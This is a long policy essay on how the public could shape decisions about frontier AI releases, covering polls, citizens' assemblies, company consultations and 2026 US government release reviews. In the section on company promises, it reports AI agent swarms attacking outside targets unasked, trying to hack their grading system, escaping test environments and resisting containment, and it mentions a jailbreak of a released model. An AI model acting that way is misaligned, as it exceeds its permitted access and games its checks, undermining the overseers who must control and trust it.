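Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues later revised the earlier findings in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). They ran many experiments, some with imaginary scenarios and some in real settings. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they got the outcome they wanted had by far the strongest influence. The researchers concluded that governments can win little acceptance through the procedures available to them. The two papers can be reconciled, because someone can believe that a vote was a legitimate way to decide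 and still be unwilling to go along with the result.

Moral conviction seems to further weaken the effect of fair procedure on whether people accept a decision. In 2000 federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives in Miami so that he could return to his father. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed the same Americans about the case before and after the raid. People with strong moral views judged the result mainly by whether it matched those views, and their earlier opinion of the government's fairness mattered little. Fair procedure may do just as little to reconcile people to a decision about AI if they believe that a new model could kill everyone, or that holding it back will let cancer patients die.

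In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), an experimenter set work goals for students. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Those who gave their opinion afterwards still thought the process fairer than those who gave none did. A regulator could therefore make itself look more legitimate by holding hearings that it intended to ignore. Such hearings would fail the test drawn from Pettit, that a challenge must have some chance of success, but a survey of the participants might not reveal that failure.

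People also care how well an arrangement works. In *The Importance of Input and Output Legitimacy in Democratic Governance*, Michael Strebel, Daniel Kübler and Frank Marcinkowski (2019) ran a survey experiment in four West European countries. Participants compared imaginary arrangements whose features varied at random, which let the researchers measure how much each feature affected the choice. Participants cared about both citizens' influence on decisions and the quality of the results. For AI, however, the public could seldom judge the results, and would probably credit a careless regulator for years of good luck.

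In *Bring in the Experts?* (2022), Eri Bertsou asked Europeans about independent experts and elected representatives at different stages of policymaking, and found that their preference for experts depended on the stage and the issue. Most AI polls don't separate these stages. A respondent who wants "independent experts to regulate AI" might want them to design the tests, run them, or decide whether a model that nearly passed may go on sale, and only the last role lets the experts choose how much risk to accept.

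### Trust is not consent

Participants in these experiments rated imaginary decisions, so they could not lose their lives, jobs or medical treatment by accepting one. Acceptance of a real decision might therefore be lower, or it might be higher because people often get used to a decision once it has taken effect.

Poll respondents likewise give up nothing by stating a preference, and a voter who tells pollsters that AI should slow down can still choose a candidate who disagrees. In Gold's poll, AI came last of 13 issues that voters cared about. Navigator Research found that the share putting AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, compared with 61% for inflation.

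People also cannot easily consent to something they know little about. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5% said yes and 37% said no, while 54% said they did not know enough. If people say they trust a body without knowing how much risk it would accept, they are deferring blindly in Lafont's sense. Opinions can change when people have time to learn, which is the reason for citizens' assemblies. Even well-informed Americans answering a poll cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya.

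Pollsters could ask more useful questions than whether AI is moving too fast. They could ask whether people would wait a year for a new model, with its possible medical benefits, to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and whether they would still wait to cut it from 0.2% to 0.1%. The answers would show roughly how bad people think the catastrophe would be compared with the delay, which questions about trust cannot show. Pollsters would have to word each question in several ways and allow for the fact that most people find small probabilities hard to compare.

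## Trials of citizens' assemblies and public consultations

Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can give only broad indications of what the public thinks about competing plans for AI. Citizens' assemblies let a smaller group learn about the subject before sharing its views. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021.

### From the lottery to the vote

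Organisers begin with a question, called the remit, and a population that the members should mirror. In 2024 Taiwan's government wanted to know what to do about online scam adverts that used deepfakes, AI imitations of famous people. Officials sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 who matched the country's population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, moderated by AI software, and members had to convince their group before an idea could go further. The proposals included making platforms pay for losses from deepfake adverts and slowing down platforms that broke the rules. About 85% of the members agreed, and a law followed with support from several parties.

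Most assemblies take longer and often meet in person over several weekends. Members hear experts and campaigners, question them, talk in small groups with trained facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them. An outside organisation often runs the process, much as a specialist company supplies voting machines, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025).

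The lottery does not guarantee a fair sample, because people can refuse the invitation. Suppose that 30% of the population is very worried about AI, and that 4% of the worried people accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Worried people will then make up 46% of the volunteers. Matching the volunteers to the census by age, sex and region won't correct this, so organisers also have to ask people what they think of AI and balance the group by their answers.

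Chance also affects an assembly's verdict. If 55% of the public would approve a model's release, a random group of 100 will still contain a majority against it about 13% of the time, before any discussion. With 1,000 members the chance falls below 0.1%, but 1,000 people can't hold one conversation. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what an informed public would want. The 85% result in Taiwan is much stronger evidence, although it concerned scam adverts, which few people have any reason to defend.

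### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the answers slightly and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic also used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released.

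The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objects that the participants' principles affected only part of the training. It also thinks the organisers explained too little, since participants proposed principles such as "AI should be more convenient". Anthropic had not promised to adopt anything. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and comments that the team requested from the model.

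OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023, to test ways of collecting "democratic inputs" on how AI should behave. One suggested question was whether an AI should by default reflect the typical person in the world or in the user's country. OpenAI's call for proposals, quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, described the experiments as not intended to be binding, at least for the time being. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The Odyssean Institute calls the programme disconnected from OpenAI's release decisions.

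OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,000 Americans. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, said the main message was that respondents wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users.

Meta has run the largest deliberations. In 2022, it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, who discussed harassment on its virtual reality platform in small online groups. Two forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people to discuss AI chatbots, including what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data. Meta used the results to inform its policies and products but made the final decisions itself.

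In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Participants didn't hear evidence or talk to one another, so this was closer to a very large survey than to an assembly. It also reached only people who already used Claude.

These exercises show that companies can organise public consultations quickly and that ordinary people will take part in large numbers. But no company put a scaling decision to the participants. Company officers decided whether to build a more capable chatbot, and participants could say only how a chatbot should behave, for example when talking about politics.

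Public bodies have put broader questions to citizens. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and openness about how algorithms make decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The newest large European panel, on democratic resilience, ended in November 2026 (the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*). Around 150 people took part over three months, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026), a summary of the Commission's announcement. Technology was only one of the panel's subjects, and the Commission has promised to use the recommendations in its work but has not committed to adopting them.

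A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens to deliberate as part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on the subject, and in September it was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed options for involving citizens in this governance, such as attaching regional public panels to international summits and scientific reports.

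### How much power the sponsor gives away

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such exercises, which they call Democracy Levels. They borrowed the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. On their scale, control passes from whoever now decides alone to a democratic process. Applied to the release of AI models, the levels would look like this:

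| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone |
| L1 | The company consults an assembly when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the advice itself |
| L2 | The assembly writes a rule that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it, using a procedure or criteria set beforehand |
| L3 | The company cannot veto the rule |
| L4 | A binding assembly meets automatically in certain conditions, for example whenever a model passes a set level of capability |
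| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's AI forums at about L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same 1,000 people by fixing in advance how it would edit, accept or reject their principles. A company that ignores the advice at L1 risks only embarrassment, so L1 adds little to accountability in Bovens's sense.

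A high level does not make a decision democratic by itself. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, makes binding decisions on individual Facebook posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, whether the company is able to bind itself, and whether people know about and accept the arrangement. They warn that giving binding power to a badly informed group could lock in a bad decision. (Two of them worked at Meta, and the lead author's foundation develops the scale, so they aren't neutral about companies trying this.)

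They think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to make sharing power worthwhile. Releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon fits this description well. They list setting the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release as one decision that might qualify. A company could start at L2 for releases and use a higher level for the rules on how its chatbot behaves.

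### What happened in Ireland and France

Governments have more experience than companies of receiving recommendations they don't like. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman. It recommended legalising same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then studied the report, and in 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

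Irish governments have held referendums on six questions raised by the country's well-known citizens' assemblies and constitutional convention. Voters approved three, on same-sex marriage, abortion and abolishing the offence of blasphemy. They rejected a lower minimum age for presidents and, in 2024, new constitutional wording on families and on care. Many other recommendations never reached a referendum. For example, the convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government abandoned its promise to put this to voters.

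From October 2019 to June 2020, the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate worked out how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. President Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without a filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. They made 149, and he immediately rejected three. French journalists checked the rest in 2021 and found that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the proposals as written and dropped about half. The government counted far more as adopted because it included weakened versions. For instance, the members had proposed ending domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

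The Irish and French results probably differ partly because of the questions each assembly was asked. The Irish members answered a few questions that voters could settle with a yes or no, and constitutional changes required a referendum anyway. Ministries or industries opposed many of the 149 French proposals, and the government could weaken them one at a time. An assembly on AI would probably do better with one narrow question, such as how much risk of a mass-casualty attack a release may carry, than with a request to design AI policy.

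The share of recommendations that a government adopts is an imperfect measure of success, because a government can raise that share by asking only about things it already wanted to do.

### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed consulting the whole world about what AI is for and who should govern it. With a few years to spare she would prefer meetings in person in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for random selection. She fears that there may not be enough time, so her plan has a quick stage that slower ones can correct:

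- AI chatbots ask their users what AI should do and never do, and AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. The draft would show where regions disagree.
- People from around the world discuss the draft online with one another, in real time and with AI facilitators, and replace the parts that don't survive.
- Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, accepts, amends or replaces the text.

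Only the chatbot companies have two-way contact with enough people for the quick consultation. According to Landemore, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. But those users are far from representative of humanity, because AI use is so uneven between countries. Landemore answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. That argument holds for a text that people can amend, but it wouldn't help if companies used an unrepresentative draft to justify a release that nobody could undo.

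The AI models that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. She suggests having several models debate each other to leave a record of rejected positions, but admits that a few companies would still control all of them. Her main safeguard is the later human discussion, but that is the first part of the plan to run out of time.

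### An assembly to set the pace

A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) addressed the scaling decision. Leaders of rival companies had just agreed publicly that AI was moving too fast. Landemore and Tang argue that these leaders still can't simply slow down, because their companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China, and each race gives people a reason to continue the other.

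They compare both races to Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag, which would feed everyone for days, only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so they leave only when they stop trusting each other. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Some invented numbers show why trust matters so much. They give one country's gain, depending on what its rival does:

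| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

Let q be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 6q + 4(1 − q), so slowing down is the better choice if q is above 50%. Inspections that raise q from 40% to 60% would change the decision without anyone having to force it.

The more companies there are in a race, the more each one needs to trust its rivals. If a company has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to keep a promise, there is a 59% chance that all five will, assuming they decide independently. At 85% each, the chance is only 44%, and the company should race.

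Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do much of the verifying. But the companies would hire them and also define the risk thresholds, which would hardly reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

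The argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If the gain from racing ahead of a rival that slows down is 12 instead of 6, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, and better information won't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and American officials sometimes talk as if they believe they are in one. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI means superintelligence. But anyone who puts the chance of human extinction above ten per cent should see little value in winning. Evidence about the danger might then do more to bring about a slowdown than a witness would, because it would change what the officials think they are competing for.

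If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a slowdown needs penalties. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), written a week before the joint essay, uses the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to argue for shared rules instead of voluntary promises. That treaty went beyond assurance by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

It is also unclear how an assembly would become credible to both Washington and Beijing. Each government would have to allow a lottery on its territory to select members, and members who criticised their government might have to return to live under it. The assembly would depend on the evaluators for every technical fact, since its members could not inspect a computer cluster. It could choose thresholds independently of the companies, which now set their own.

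### Four tasks an assembly might have

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four jobs that proposals tend to treat as one, and thinks assemblies suit some much better than others.

Citizens' assemblies are best suited to setting values. Members can discuss how much risk society should accept, and for what benefits, without the pressure of a technical emergency. In the earlier formula, they could decide how many times worse a catastrophe would be than a delay. Unlike a poll, an assembly can also show members that their answers change with the wording of the question and let them work out what they really think.

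Diagnosing an incident is the task least suited to a citizens' assembly. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, the company's own engineers took about two months to understand the significance of what they had seen. A hundred people without technical training would have taken longer, and briefing them fully might have spread details that help attackers. Xiyue thinks somebody else should do this job, though not because citizens are incapable of understanding the basics.

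An emergency response has to be quick, but it still uses public power. Xiyue argues that an assembly should set limits beforehand and leave officials to act within them. In a hypothetical example, members might agree that a regulator may suspend a model for up to 14 days without a hearing if the model spreads by itself, but must then give its reasons to a court. Officials will keep some discretion because they will meet cases that nobody foresaw.

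An assembly could also review conduct afterwards, asking whether officials or companies kept to the limits and behaved acceptably. Members with no career in the field have little reason to protect anyone. But they would know the outcome, and might condemn a reasonable decision that went badly or praise a reckless one that turned out well. They would also need the power to see internal documents. A review can't undo an irreversible mistake, so it would matter mainly for the next decision.

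### Time, secrecy, organisers and binding force

AI companies can release several models while an assembly is meeting. The French convention took almost nine months, the Cambridge lay board of 1976 more than four, and the latest European panel three. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes can be very slow but don't have to be, and that experiments inside companies may move faster than governments. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* cites ten European panels with about 2,000 members in total and argues that such panels can reconvene very quickly.

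Reconvening an assembly is quick because its members already know the subject. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative citizens who would train for three months and then serve for two years. But members who spend two years among AI experts may stop thinking like the people they represent. A simpler way to save time is to use an assembly for the risk limit, which changes slowly, and not for each model.

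Assembly members can't judge whether a model passed a test if the results are too dangerous to show them. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) calls for methods that let outsiders check a company's claims without seeing everything, and points out that outsiders can't yet even confirm that the model a company tested is the one it released. Some software makers already publish a fingerprint for each component, a short code that changes if anyone alters the component. Fingerprints for AI models would let an assembly check that the model it was hearing about was the one released. Members still wouldn't know whether the tests were any good, so they would need cleared experts they had some reason to trust.

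Organisers can influence the result because they write the question, choose the speakers and prepare the briefing papers. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext, told the podcast Denizen that random selection removes the pressure of re-election, campaign money and the lobbying that follows. That protects the members, but lobbyists can lobby the organisers instead. In the Tech Policy Press proposal, AI experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and members would choose among constitutions that came partly from the AI companies. To limit organisers' influence, opposing sides could each nominate speakers, and members could call their own witnesses, as the Cambridge board did. Software facilitators need the same scrutiny, because a company that supplies the moderator can influence every table at once.

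Lafont argues that people who did not take part in an assembly have no particular reason to defer to its majority, even if it was perfectly run. This objection is strongest against a binding assembly and weaker if parliament or the voters make the final decision, as in Ireland.

Landemore does not expect a global constitution for AI to be enforceable in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades, though many signatories break it every day. She thinks countries and companies that refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. However, the United States is home to most of the leading companies and controls exports of the most advanced chips, so other countries could hardly punish it by denying it chips.

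Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also proposed adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed members with one, according to Democracy Without Borders. This would give an assembly legal power over a company's decisions. But when the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. An assembly of strangers would probably have had even less influence over the staff.

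## How decisions on frontier AI were made in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department reversed one of Anthropic's release decisions within hours. Two weeks later OpenAI held back its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. No US law requires AI companies to get a licence before they release a model, and an order President Trump signed on 2 June ruled licensing out. Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the country now has a licensing system anyway.

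### A voluntary order

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but by May the draft excluded licensing. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). So a few people who could phone the president were able to object before the decision. Pettit wanted everyone to be able to make this kind of early challenge.

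The signed text, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure that companies may join:

- Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
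- A developer can ask whether a model that it is still building qualifies.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get the model early.

The order may not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Like most executive orders, it also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the president could not have created mandatory licensing by executive order anyway without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

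The director's threshold is a judgement about how much danger justifies a review, and the public can't see it because the test is classified. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would fall below the threshold.

### The letter of 12 June

Late on a Friday afternoon, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that customers had no warning and that the threat of criminal penalties made the company comply.

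The letter did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the two sides' versions:

| | Sacks's account of the government's position | Anthropic's account |
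|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak did | Made a cyber weapon usable | Found a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| Who found it | A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon | A tester |
| Whether other models could do the same | The government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models | Yes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| Why the dispute ended in an order | Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | A misunderstanding |

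The dispute between Anthropic and the US government is partly factual, and a competent tester could probably settle that part by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks. The rest is about risk tolerance. Anthropic thought no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow flaw would halt nearly all new releases. The US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch. Nobody independent of both sides publicly ruled on either question.

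The Commerce Department's legal power was also uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely relied on export controls, which let officials impose a licence requirement by letter. This was the first time the government had used them to control access to an AI model. Export controls are best suited to a model's weights, but Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when customers use the model. The controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to it. The department therefore seems to have used a power in June that the House had thought required a new law.

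The government's motive is unclear too. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials mainly wanted to hurt a company they disliked and were not seriously frightened by the model. But the administration could have sent the same letter out of real concern about hacking.

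Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and both models were back the next day. Some American organisations that defend critical infrastructure had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier. In return, 9to5Mac reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future releases. It also tightened its filters, which it expects to flag harmless coding requests more often. CyberScoop thinks the new filters will probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

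Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire. The administration had ruled out preclearance four weeks earlier, so his use of "approve" is surprising.

### A request that was hard to refuse

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". According to the risk consultancy RANE, the company did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad release.

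In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Conner argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a rival. This could work without any legal duty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-week delay costs a company $100 million and a shutdown like Anthropic's would cost $2 billion. The company should then agree to wait if it thinks refusing brings more than a 5% chance of a shutdown.

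Conner's critics could reply that OpenAI may have shared the government's worries and wanted a cautious launch for its own reasons, since GPT-5.6 was also good at hacking. Altman's message counts against this, because he said OpenAI had planned an open launch and was working to get to one as fast as it could.

People who disagree about much else have reached Conner's conclusion. When Trump signed the order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that it would become involuntary preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out any rules.

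An informal request is worse for accountability than a licence in one respect. If a company agrees to a request, the company and the officials who made it can each say that the other decided. When an agency refuses a licence, its decision usually has a date, a legal basis and an author, and a company or a member of the public can challenge it.

### Seven pages that the public cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the end of July, within Trump's 60-day deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Companies that were not invited knew no more than the public, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

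People who attended the meetings described the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers models with closed weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the abilities or the risks. Various officials review the models, and no single office is responsible. During the 30 days, developers must store the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log who uses it.

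The framework covers releases that a company can reverse, as Anthropic did within hours, but exempts models with published weights, which nobody can recall. The White House has not explained this choice. One possible reason is that reviewing American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones, which were advancing quickly. But a check before release is most useful when a recall is impossible, so the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds.

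Officials also asked companies to submit models close to release, not early versions, so a company could use a model in its own research for months before any government tester saw it. That delay matters a great deal if AI is speeding up its own development, as people who build it say.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, asked the Trump administration for its AI testing framework in August and sued on 1 September. They reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objects that the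 executive is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government says that its disclosure could cause grave damage to national security.
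- For the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order of 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final one.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

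Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the test questions could teach attackers, and the partners' names come from the companies' confidential customer lists. There seems to be less reason to hide who conducts a review, how long it lasts, what happens if a company refuses, or which law allows it. To illustrate the danger, the Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly clears one political party, but not the other, for early access to a new model before an election.

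Officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. Informal reporting leaves few records for a judge to check later.

In October Trump also chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI's risks and opportunities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. It has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Members of the public may now be able to comment on the policy,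 though they can't read its text.

### What the companies promised

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause scaling its models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and others had signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the statement's organisers cited the February decision.

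The episode is an example of the time-inconsistency problem. A company can easily promise to stop while the danger is distant, then withdraw the promise when stopping becomes hard. Employees and critics could complain, but no outside body could make Anthropic keep its promise or even explain its decision. The best defence of the decision is that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on.

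Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown shared by several companies, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and in the OpenAI incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. By pacing he meant giving companies time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

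Anthropic immediately committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar pledge the same month. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Examining training would cover the early decisions that the government's framework misses.

Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order changes, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave. An evaluator who works by invitation can find a problem and have no way to make anyone fix it.

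The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, added more checks inside companies. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- Staff monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks.
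- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that people fix the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside their tests. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before any of the company's models hacked outsiders (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that hears directly from safety staff might have caught this, so the accord addresses a real weakness. But directors usually answer to shareholders, the companies don't have to make the reports public, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no legal penalty.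 Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord "a start".

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

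Keeping a model internal would take it out of the government's release review. The public knows about the argument only because employees talked to a reporter. Those employees have influence but, like the directors, don't answer to the public.

### Congress, the states and the election

Congress passed no law in 2026 on who may release an advanced AI model. The House passed its bill on remote access, and members introduced several others, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Senators wrote letters asking about the framework. Gold (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democrats wanted to know how far the industry had influenced it. Officials don't have to reply to such letters, and members of the minority party can't normally force them to testify.

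Existing US laws on frontier AI come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, the part of scaling that the federal framework largely omits. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's elected attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law, due to take effect in 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

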